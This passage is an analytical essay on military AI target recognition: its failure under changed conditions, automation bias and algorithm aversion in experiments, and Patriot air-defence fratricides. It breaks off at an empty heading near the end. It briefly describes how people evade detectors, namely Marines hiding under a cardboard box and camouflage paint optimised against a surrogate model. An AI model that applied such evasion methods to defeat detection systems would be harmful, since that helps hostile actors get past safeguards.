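An enemy can look for the conditions in which a detector fails. A well-known example comes from Squad X, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to let infantry squads work with AI and autonomous systems (DARPA, 2019). Paul Scharre describes it in *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells his account. Marines spent six days walking in front of a system so that it could learn to detect people. On the seventh day, eight Marines tried to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held up a stripped fir tree as cover.

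The account relies on the recollection of Phil Root, a DARPA official, and covers a single day. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the result did not show what AI could do in 2023, and it shows even less about a detector in 2026. It does show how quickly people with no technical knowledge can find a gap in what a system detects. The detector missed people giggling inside a cardboard box, whom a human sentry would have noticed.

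*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) describes a more technical method of camouflaging vehicles. Researchers alternated between training a program to imitate how a detector would respond to a painted vehicle and searching for the paint that gave the lowest detection score. Attackers face distribution shift too. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) points out that patterns developed in a simulator may be hard to carry over to real vehicles.

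Tests of target recognition sometimes use decoys because they are cheaper than real vehicles. In the first of the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises, in late 2020, an algorithm had to find an inflatable tank in the open at a base in North Carolina, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. This was a sensible first trial of the data links but an odd test of recognition, because marking an inflatable tank as a real one would be a mistake in war.

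### Five situations that call for limits

Suppose a battalion has a detector that finds tanks in drone video. In desert tests it found 90% of the tanks, and 80% of its alerts were right. In January the battalion moves to a snowy forest, where civilians drive logging trucks. The commander should forbid or restrict the detector if it has not been tested in the current conditions, its task has no checkable right answer, its errors would do too much harm given how often they occur, there is no time to check its output, or there is no fallback.

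Nobody has measured this detector in a winter forest. The nearest public evidence is discouraging, since Shaya's network, trained on sandstone and bare soil, was right about 20% of the time in woodland without any snow. Alblas and colleagues explain that nobody can test an image classifier on every possible input, and that the buyer of another company's model may know little about its training data. But the battalion can run a small test of its own. It parks its tanks in 60 different positions under the trees, flies over them, and finds that the detector marks 24. That is 40%, with a margin of error of roughly

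2 × √(0.4 × 0.6 / 60) ≈ 0.13

so the true rate is probably between 27% and 53%. Even such a rough result rules out the 90% from the desert. The positions need to be really different, because 60 frames from one video are little better than one frame. And the enemy's tanks may be harder to find than the battalion's own.

A patrol can check whether an object is a tank, but not whether the tanks will attack tomorrow. According to CSIS, a former technical chief of Maven said language models can help analysts interpret an adversary's intent. An enemy commander may not have decided yet, or may call off an attack after seeing the defenders prepare, which would make a good forecast look wrong. Some predictions can be checked. *Raven Sentry*, an Army War College article, describes a system in Afghanistan that predicted where attacks would happen, and its users could count how often attacks followed.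 Cropsey, an Air Force official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, favours narrow uses because people then have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. The battalion's staff could reasonably use a model to list what the enemy might do, but should not accept its percentage likelihood for each possibility.

The tolerable error rate depends on what follows from an error. If acting on a right alert has a benefit *B* and acting on a wrong one does harm *C*, acting makes sense only when the chance *p* that the alert is right satisfies

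*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

A second look by a drone takes a few minutes. If finding a tank is worth 19 times as much as those minutes, a 5% chance that the alert is right is enough to send the drone. For a strike, the commander might judge a wrong one 19 times as bad as a right one is good, and the chance then has to exceed 95%. Say the battalion checks 100 alerts in the forest and 40 are right. That 40% rate is high enough to send a drone but far too low for a strike. The ratios are judgements, and the law of war sets limits that no ratio can override, but writing the ratios down shows when an officer is applying the standard for a second look to a strike.

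Militaries already vary their tolerance for errors with the setting. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson relays an argument that US forces would accept more recognition errors in a war at sea than in a city, because civilian ships would have had time to leave the area and the main worry would be US ships. Ukrainian drone companies interviewed for Air Force Times said that they always leave the final strike decision to a human operator, and one said this was to protect civilians.

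If the detector produces 50 alerts an hour and an analyst needs two minutes to compare each with a thermal image, one analyst can check only 30 an hour, leaving 20 unchecked. The battalion can add an analyst, search a smaller area or raise the score at which the software shows an alert, though raising the score means missing more tanks. Letting the 20 through unchecked would skip the human review the system was meant to have.

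The battalion also needs a way to do the job with the detector switched off. If it has moved its video analysts to other work because the detector did well in the desert, the commander will be tempted to keep a bad system running, since the battalion would have nothing to replace it. Regular shifts without the software would keep the analysts in practice and show how well they do alone.

For this battalion the limits might look as follows.

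| Proposed use in the winter forest | Decision |
|---|---|
| Choosing where a drone looks next | Allow |
| Estimating the number of tanks | Allow only as a rough range, corrected with the local test |
| Striking an alert | Forbid unless other evidence confirms that it is a tank |
| Declaring a road clear | Forbid, because the detector misses about six tanks in ten |
| Forecasting whether the tanks will attack | Forbid |

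This table is better than a blanket yes or no. A no would have discarded a useful pointer for the drone, and a yes would have let a column of trucks drive down a road because the screen was empty.

### When knowledge of a system expires

The local test is valid only for the software version and camera used and for the conditions that January, so the battalion has to test again when the snow melts.

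Improving a model can also make operators' knowledge of its errors outdated. Suppose the old version missed 20 tanks in 100, mostly those beside buildings, and the analysts learned to look there. An update reduces the misses to 12, but 7 of these are tanks under netting that the old version found. The analysts keep checking beside buildings, but they now need to learn to check for netting too.

The early months of the war in Ukraine show why a military may accept this drawback. Bateman and Manson discuss how American staff gathered new satellite images of the line of Russian tanks on the road to Kyiv and had companies retrain the algorithms on them overnight. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores recovered, though it took time. Waiting for a long test would have meant keeping a version that everyone knew was failing. But an analyst who came on shift after an overnight retraining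 was using software whose typical errors nobody had yet seen.

The model inside a system may be replaced without any visible change on the screen. Anthropic's Claude was supplying the language-model functions in the Maven Smart System when, in 2026, the Pentagon told its vendors to remove Claude from the products they use in Pentagon work, after a dispute over permitted uses. President Trump gave federal agencies six months to move to other models. CSIS reports that Anthropic challenged the decision in court, and that Palantir says its software can work with different models. A staff officer could therefore be using the same interface with a new model that fabricates different information.

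Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, draw a lesson from the Boeing 737 Max, though its flight-control software was not AI in the modern sense. New engine positions changed how the aircraft flew. Boeing added software that made it fly like the older 737, which let the company sell it as an update that did not require extensive new pilot training. False sensor readings led the software to push the nose down repeatedly, which the pilots' experience of the older 737 had not prepared them for. Two aircraft crashed, the first with 189 people on board. Christianson and colleagues recommend introducing military AI gradually, through training and exercises, before certifying it for full use.

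Regular retesting catches some of these changes. In 2024 an officer of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which uses Maven, said the corps had been measuring the system's performance since 2020 and repeated the test every 90 days, with staff standing over the analysts as they confirmed or rejected the software's labels. AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey* reports that the officer gave the system a "C". A 90-day interval suits slow changes but is too long when an enemy can adapt in a day, as the Marines did. A new model version, a new sensor, a change of season or an unexplained run of errors should each trigger a retest. Any accuracy figure on a briefing slide should include the model version and the test date.

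### If war never matches the test

A serious objection to a rule against use outside tested conditions is that no battlefield matches a test range, so the rule, read strictly, would forbid every use. It would also have kept Maven out of Ukraine, where the images used to fix it came from. The people who would do the work instead also operate outside the conditions they trained in. Lawfare cites a 2015 US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people and a 2021 US strike that killed ten civilians after a misidentification. On this view, a system should be judged by whether operators do better with it than without it.

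People also never see most of the material. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its images. Manson reports that Maven detected people in drone footage whom human screeners had missed.

The comparison is fair, but its result depends on what the unaided people would have done. For example, a team might have 1,000 drone images, 50 of which show a tank, and time to examine 100. The team recognises 84% of the tanks it looks at, as in the 2024 figures.

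| How the team chooses its 100 images | Tanks among them | Tanks recognised |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5 | about 4 |
| Software that finds 30% of tanks chooses them | 15 | about 13 |
| Scouts' reports show where to look | 20 | about 17 |

Even software that performs as poorly as Maven in snow would triple the yield of a random search, though it would do worse than a team with good scouts. Combining the scouts and the software might well work best, but only a trial could show whether it does. In the second row, 35 tanks are in images that the software did not flag, so it would badly mislead anyone who used it to declare the area empty, even though it helps the team find tanks.

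The objection therefore defeats the case for an absolute ban, but the five situations are still reasons for limits. A military that argues the system beats unaided people also needs to know how well its people do in the same snow, with the same images and the same amount of time. According to Manson, the Maven team struggled to work this out because it had no baseline for human performance.

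## Why people over-rely on machine advice, and how often

An operator can rely too heavily on a machine even when it is working within its tested conditions. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared people who flew a simple simulated aircraft with and without a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment.

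Eighty students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point on a map. Half the students had an aid that announced each of these events and gave an instruction for responding. The experimenters told this group that the aid could fail but that the gauges and the map were always right. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction at 6 others.

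| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events that the aid did not announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events at which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | about 6 (by subtraction) |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

People with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events (omission errors), against 3% for people without it. They also followed 65% of the wrong instructions (commission errors), although the gauges or the map contradicted every one. Nearly a quarter of them followed all six. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) gives the same three percentages for the published article. Skitka's report also gives 65% accuracy on the unannounced events, but its averages imply 59%, and those averages add up to its totals.

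The article's abstract says that people without the aid outperformed those with it. That is true of the 12 events that the aid got wrong, but over all 100 events the aided group did better. The aid added about 0.13 correct responses for each event it handled well and cost about 0.52 for each one it did not. If people had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed on a share *x* of events, where

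0.13 × (1 − *x*) = 0.52 × *x*, so *x* ≈ 0.20

The real aid failed on 12% of events, so it was worth having if every error is equally serious. But four correct button presses would not make up for a missile crew shooting down a friendly aircraft because of one wrong instruction.

### A good record lowers vigilance

People stop looking for errors that they rarely find. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with aids whose accuracy was constantly high than with aids whose accuracy varied between high and low. Users probably remember to check an aid that sometimes does badly, and get little practice at catching errors with a steadily accurate one. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of accuracy, because the varying aids were both less accurate on average and less predictable.

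A more accurate aid can still be at least as safe as a less accurate one, even if people catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose analysts catch 80% of the errors of a system that is right 80% of the time, but only 20% of the errors of a system that is right 95% of the time. Both systems let through 4 wrong outputs out of 100, so the reduced checking cancels out the gain in accuracy. If the system is right 99% of the time, only 1 wrong output gets through even if the analysts catch nothing. The review concerned how readily people accept a machine's errors, but a brigade also needs to know how often the machine is wrong.

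The students in Skitka's study underestimated the aid's accuracy but still followed most of its wrong instructions. Its instructions were right 94% of the time, and the students put the figure at 82% on average. These results do not fit the explanation that a good record causes over-reliance by making people overestimate the machine. Telling the students the aid's true accuracy would not have corrected their over-reliance, since the true figure was higher than their own estimate.

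The students' beliefs may still have mattered. In the report's table of correlations, students made fewer errors if they thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often, although the report's text interprets this the other way round. Students who believed they were more accurate when they followed the aid made more errors. That belief was correct for most events, which may be why they kept it for the few where it was false.

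### Checking costs effort, and pressure raises the cost

Following advice saves the work of checking it. Aviation Today quotes Skitka and colleagues as saying that most people "will take the road of least cognitive effort". Checking also seems to achieve less as the machine becomes more accurate. If each check takes two minutes and exposes any error, an analyst whose system is right 80% of the time finds an error about every 10 minutes of checking. At 99% accuracy, finding one takes about 200 minutes, and at 99.9% it takes about 33 hours.

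A check is still worth making when

(1 − *a*) × *k* × *L* > *c*

where *a* is the system's accuracy, *k* the share of its errors that the check exposes, *L* the harm done by acting on an error and *c* the cost of the check. For a strike, *L* is so large that two minutes are well spent even on a very accurate system. But the analyst pays *c* every time, while other people suffer most of *L*. An analyst who never learns what was in the vehicle may also never discover that a skipped check did any harm.

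Professionals also over-rely on machine advice. Aviation Today describes an experiment in which pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and the cockpit's alert system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that they could consult five other indicators of a fire. Nearly all of them shut the engine down. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that, without other signs, it would be safer to leave the engine running. An apparent engine fire also makes delay feel dangerous, so the pilots may have thought they had no time to check.

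Checking is even harder when people have other work to do. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed research on complacency, which in this field means monitoring an automated task too little. They found that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not overcome it. Skitka's students had a competing task throughout, because they had to track a target that never stopped moving. The aid did not make the session feel any easier to them, and they tracked the target no better than the students without it.

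The evidence on workload is mixed. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed errors that the prescribing software did not flag and acted on incorrect alerts. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither more complex tasks nor interruptions increased these errors. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports clinical work by Heudel and colleagues in which automation bias was especially pronounced under time pressure, in ambiguous or rare cases, and where the software encouraged people to accept its output by default. The results may differ because people can return to a check after an interruption but not after a deadline.

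The same paper describes an experiment by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. They felt more confident and less burdened with the system, even in cases where they had changed a right answer to a wrong one. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases. This is a problem for operators because people decide when to stop checking partly by whether they feel they have thought a question through.

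### Responsibility feels shared

People tend to work less hard in a group than alone, which psychologists call *social loafing*. Skitka and colleagues suggest that a computer can have the same effect as a human teammate. After the flight experiment, the students rated how far the aid had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. These ratings correlated with both omission errors (0.44) and commission errors (0.66). Because the ratings came afterwards, however, some students who had followed the aid throughout may have rated it highly to explain their own behaviour.

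In war, people may also defer to a machine partly to avoid guilt if the decision turns out badly. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues call this *moral buffering* in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* For example, a gunner who fires at what the software has labelled a rifle can later put some of the blame on the software. They present this as a concern from the literature, and their own experiment did not measure it.

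In Skitka's test of 144 students, adding a second person made no significant difference to how often participants missed unannounced events or followed wrong instructions. Forty-eight students flew alone and the rest flew in pairs, with both members responsible for monitoring the instruments. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of 6 unannounced events and followed 3.25 of 6 wrong instructions. The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so a partner with nothing else to do might have helped more, but a second officer in a military approval chain usually has other work too.

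Holding people accountable also has limited effect. Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whether or not they had been told they were, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. This may only show that conscientious pilots check more, since the researchers could not assign a sense of accountability at random. They also found the link only when they went back over the data.

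When explaining their decisions, the pilots also tended to "remember" expected signs that had not been there. An operator who sincerely reports checking a target against the video may therefore be mistaken, which is a problem for any investigation that relies on interviews.

### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether knowing about AI protects people from over-relying on its advice. They gave 9,000 adults in nine countries the aircraft-identification task that Kahn and colleagues later gave to West Point cadets. In both studies, participants first answered alone, then received advice that was randomly right or wrong and could change their answer.

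The researchers also combined three measures into an index of each person's background in AI: familiarity (how much the person had heard, read or studied about AI), knowledge (answers to two quiz questions), and experience (programming and using AI products). The table gives the estimated share of people who changed their answer after advice from the AI.

| Measure | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
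|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

People with a little background in AI were thus the most willing to change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who have learned a little about a subject overestimate their knowledge. Complete beginners distrust the machine, people with slight knowledge trust it too much, and people who know more understand its limits.

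The curve is real but doesn't fully support this explanation. The study counted a changed answer the same way whether the advice was right or wrong, so 25% is not the rate of automation bias. The high end of the curve is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly and three-quarters scored below about 0.31 on an index that ran to nearly 0.9.

Horowitz and Kahn also looked at answers that people changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong, which comes closer to measuring good judgement. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, about half of these changes were improvements for those with little background in AI, and nearly 70% for those with a lot. This suggests that background in AI helped people choose which advice to take.

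Confidence in one's own ability mattered too. People who got every practice aircraft wrong changed their answer after AI advice more than 25% of the time, while people with perfect practice scores did so 18% of the time. This is sensible because poor performers have more to gain from advice.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets from a compulsory course at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier trials, and civilians in 9.0%. In a regression limited to trials with wrong advice, the rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

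The two pairs of figures describe much the same errors divided by different totals. The total for the lower pair is all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right and this error was impossible. The advice was wrong in only about half of the trials, so leaving out the others roughly doubles the rate. The regression also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, which accounts for small remaining differences.

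It is arguably more informative to narrow the total further, to cases where the person was right to begin with. The task had only two possible answers, so wrong advice could mislead only those people. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and civilians 52%. If those shares also held in the easier trials, the rates would be as follows.

| Errors as a share of | Cadets | Civilians |
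|---|---|---|
| All easier trials with AI advice | 20 of 516, or 3.9% | 143 of 1,592, or 9.0% |
| Trials with wrong advice | about 8% | about 18% |
| Trials with wrong advice in which the person had first been right (estimate) | about 10% | about 35% |

The last row is a rough estimate because the easier trials, unlike the practice rounds, had time limits and partly hidden aircraft. It still shows how much a reported rate of automation bias depends on the denominator the researchers use. A commander who reads that trained personnel follow bad advice "4% of the time" should ask how often they received bad advice.

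The practice scores also complicate the comparison between the groups. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the civilians did barely better than chance. Somebody who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so many of the civilians' mistakes may have been reasonable decisions that turned out badly. The gap between the groups remained after the regression adjusted for practice scores, so skill is probably not the whole explanation, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of it.

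The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of trials and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias. These are again percentages of all trials with AI advice. In the trials where the advice was correct, both groups rejected it well over 80% of the time. Distrust can hardly explain so high a rate, because the cadets had identified most practice aircraft correctly without help and would usually have agreed with correct advice.

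The likely explanation is that Kahn and colleagues counted advice as followed only if the person changed their answer. A cadet who correctly chose "enemy", got the same advice from the AI and kept the answer would therefore have been counted as rejecting correct advice. If so, the published rates do not show how often either group rejected advice that would have corrected a mistake, or which of the two errors was more common.

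This also weakens the claim that the cadets were better calibrated. Cadets changed their answers only a little more than half as often as civilians, whatever the adviser. A group that seldom changes its answers will rarely follow wrong advice, even if it is no better at telling good advice from bad. Distinguishing better calibration from reluctance to change answers would require knowing how often each group accepted correct advice after a wrong first answer.

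Even a real difference in judgement would not show that West Point's training caused it, because nobody assigned people to the academy at random. The cadets were 72% male and came from one American institution, while the civilians were 43% male and came from nine countries. More cadets had studied science or engineering. The civilian survey dates from 2022, before chatbots came into everyday use. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying an aircraft does not depend on knowledge of technology. That is true, but people's willingness to take an algorithm's advice may well have changed in three years.

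Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove that training had an effect. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) has a bolder headline, but Horowitz says in the article that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

The experiment also did not test for omission errors, which were over ten times as common with the aid as without it in the flight experiment. An analyst prone to these errors could still do very well on the West Point test.

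### When people cannot see for themselves

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) found much higher rates in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*. Participants saw eight grey images for about two-thirds of a second each. A symbol on each image marked it as enemy or ally. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to recall which it had been. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The experimenters had reminded everyone beforehand that mistakes could kill children.

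| | Laboratory, 135 people | Online, 423 people |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot disagreed, the online group's final answers were less accurate than chance. This can happen because random advice that contradicts someone who is usually right is usually wrong. The robot's appearance mattered little. Online participants changed their answer in 67.9% of disagreements with a humanlike robot and in 65.1% with a plain machine that displayed its advice in a text box.

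People kept some of their own judgement. They were less likely to give up a right answer than a wrong one, and less likely to change "ally" to "enemy" than "enemy" to "ally".

It is debatable how unreasonable the participants were. The robot said it could make mistakes, but nobody told them that its advice was random, and they never learned whether an answer was right. Online participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Unlike Skitka's students, they overestimated the machine. Deferring to it made sense given what they believed, but they were wrong to assume that an unknown machine was competent.

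There was one clue. If someone is right 72% of the time, and a robot that is right 90% of the time makes its mistakes independently, the two will disagree in about 32% of cases:

0.72 × 0.10 + 0.28 × 0.90 ≈ 0.32

The robot disagreed half the time, as random advice would. Over 12 trials that means 6 disagreements instead of 4, a difference nobody could be expected to notice, but over 500 outputs it would mean 250 instead of about 160. A military unit that counts how often its analysts and its software disagree can therefore get a warning before anyone learns what was really there, though the count would not show which of them was wrong.

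Dobos and colleagues found nearly the opposite in a study of 81 Australian officer cadets. The cadets played gunners protecting a patrol and watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each, in which a stranger appeared with a weapon or with a harmless object such as a camera. Some clips had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of these labels were wrong. The labels, whether right or wrong, had no detectable effect on whether the cadets correctly chose to shoot or hold fire. Dobos and colleagues suggest that the cadets trusted their own eyes enough to give the labels little weight.

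If the clips were divided evenly, each kind of labelling appeared in about 320 decisions, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference of less than about 8 percentage points. But effects as large as those in Holbrook's experiments would have been obvious.

The most plausible reason for the contrast is that the Australian cadets had the stranger in front of them, whereas Holbrook's participants had only a memory of a brief image. Holbrook and colleagues found the same pattern within their own experiments, where people who changed their answers had been less confident to begin with. Both tasks were artificial, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that their task does not resemble real targeting. But an analyst with clear video is more like the Australian cadets, while a commander who has only a written target proposal is more like Holbrook's participants and has more reason to worry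 about deferring to it.

### When military personnel prefer human advice

The largest recent experiments with military personnel found that participants were reluctant to rely on the machine. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on a replica of a decision-support system used in targeting. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the two experiments gave strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information,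 and the experimenters found no evidence of automation bias.

This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes, but officers who prefer human sources may still trust software too much. Suppose 40 of 100 proposed strikes deserve approval, and officers approve 60 when a person proposes them and 50 when software does. They trust the software less than the person, yet approve too many strikes from both. An experiment can detect automation bias only if it includes proposals that participants could recognise as wrong.

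Greater caution about strikes that would kill many civilians is reasonable. It becomes aversion only if officers demand more certainty from the machine than from a person whose information is no more reliable. Extra detail made people as willing to approve the system's proposals as those of human officers, but this is an improvement only if the proposals were sound. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations.

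Aversion to machine advice has its own causes. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people lost trust in a system after seeing it fail, even if it was normally very reliable. People are also more reluctant to hand over a decision when more depends on it. Aversion can be as harmful as over-reliance. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected a correct identification by its own combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner.

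Paul Lushenko has studied what US officers say would earn their trust in AI. In *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024), service members questioned the merits of working with AI in a hypothetical war against a near-equal enemy. Their trust depended on a machine's technical specifications, its perceived effectiveness and the rules for overseeing it. The Modern War Institute's version reports that the experiment varied nine attributes of AI-enhanced weapons, including their use and the degree of oversight.

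*AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) later turned to strategic decisions. It reports a *conjoint experiment*, in which respondents judge invented systems whose features vary at random, so that the researcher can estimate how much each feature affects their judgments. The respondents were officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, who are far more senior than cadets. Their trust again depended on a combination of the system's technical performance, how it would be used, and oversight.

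These officers did not trust AI indiscriminately, but the experiments measured what they said about imaginary systems, not how they responded to real output. The two can differ, as with the airline pilots who shut down an engine on a false alert but gave the right answer on a questionnaire.

In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) studied 62 US military cadets who worked for three months in a command-and-control exercise with an assistant that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets. The assistant was a talking robot for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. The cadets then faced a hypothetical wartime dilemma and chose on a five-point scale between sacrificing soldiers and sacrificing civilians. When the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing the civilians, 49% of the cadets with a robot and 48% of those with a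 human assistant changed their answer. When the assistant next recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 cadets who had changed their answer changed it again.

The dilemma had no agreed right answer, so these changes were not errors. Some cadets might also have changed their minds simply because the experimenters asked again, and the experiment had no group without advice to test this. Still, the robot was about as persuasive as the person. The source of the advice also made little difference in the West Point experiment. Cadets changed their answers in 6.5% of cases after AI advice and 6.1% after human advice. Civilians changed theirs in 12.1% of cases after AI advice and 11.1% after human advice.

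Part of what looks like automation bias may therefore be an ordinary willingness to take advice. An officer who accepts a chatbot's assessment too readily might have accepted a confident colleague's just as readily, but the chatbot can produce far more assessments in a day.

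## Air defence crews: Patriot, Aegis and the Vincennes

Crews have worked with the US Army's Patriot batteries and the Navy's Aegis warships since the 1980s, far longer than with any modern AI system. These systems were automated, but they were not AI in today's sense. Engineers wrote their rules for classifying a radar track, whereas a modern image detector learns its rules from examples. But crews still had to decide whether to believe the label the system gave a track, as analysts today must do with a detector's labels.

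### How the Army came to rely on the automatic mode

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot from the late 1970s. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the system's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot's designers adapted Safeguard's logic for lower airspace, which is more cluttered and shared with friendly aircraft. Early studies found the logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it issued guidance telling crews not to use the automatic mode.

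During the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to control each step of an interception. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but Patriot hit none of them, and the Army was very pleased with the system afterwards. Hawley's 1992 paper on the dangers of automation in air defence had no effect. Kahn and colleagues note in their CSET report on automation bias that by 2002 Army guidance made automatic engagement the default.

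### The British Tornado

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado began its descent towards a base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew nearby was watching for ballistic missiles. A symbol on the crew's screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals, was coming towards them. The crew used the *identification friend or foe* (IFF) system to send an electronic challenge, which friendly aircraft answer automatically. They got no reply and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

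The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) explains how Patriot mistook the aircraft for a missile. Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have. The Tornado met these criteria while following the published speeds and heights for a return to base. Its IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show.

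The crew's IFF check added almost no information, because the computer had already counted the missing reply as a sign of a missile, and a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would fail the crew's check too. The crew could have checked independently by asking others which aircraft were in the area, but the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

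Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute to decide, and says the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if the crew had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The Cove's *Lessons learned*, an Australian Army article, gives three minutes from classification to destruction, which is compatible with one minute for the decision. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The British figure deserves the most weight, because the RAF inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder and statements from American witnesses. The difference matters because the crew might have had time for a radio call in a minute but not in ten seconds.

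The RAF board found that the crew was fully trained, but that the training taught crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training covered generic threats, but not the threats specific to Iraq or how to identify false alarms. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that the American inquiry found no negligence, because the crew had followed its procedures and rules of engagement. The RAF board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but listed those rules among the causes.

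### The Navy F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a further check before Patriot fired again. According to Hawley, units left the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director at battalion level ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, locked onto a Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier, and the interceptor killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

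The director may have believed the false track, but the fatal mistake was either not knowing that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgetting it under pressure. Standby was meant to give people time to think, but in automatic mode an order to prepare the batteries also caused them to fire.

The official summary gave the public much less information. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports its findings that two batteries had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile and that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, without further detail. If the same interference affected both batteries, the second report would have seemed to confirm the first but would not have been independent evidence. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight. Hawley calls this hindsight and says that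 both crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The Army's full reports are classified, so outsiders cannot settle the disagreement.

### What crews had learned about Patriot's errors

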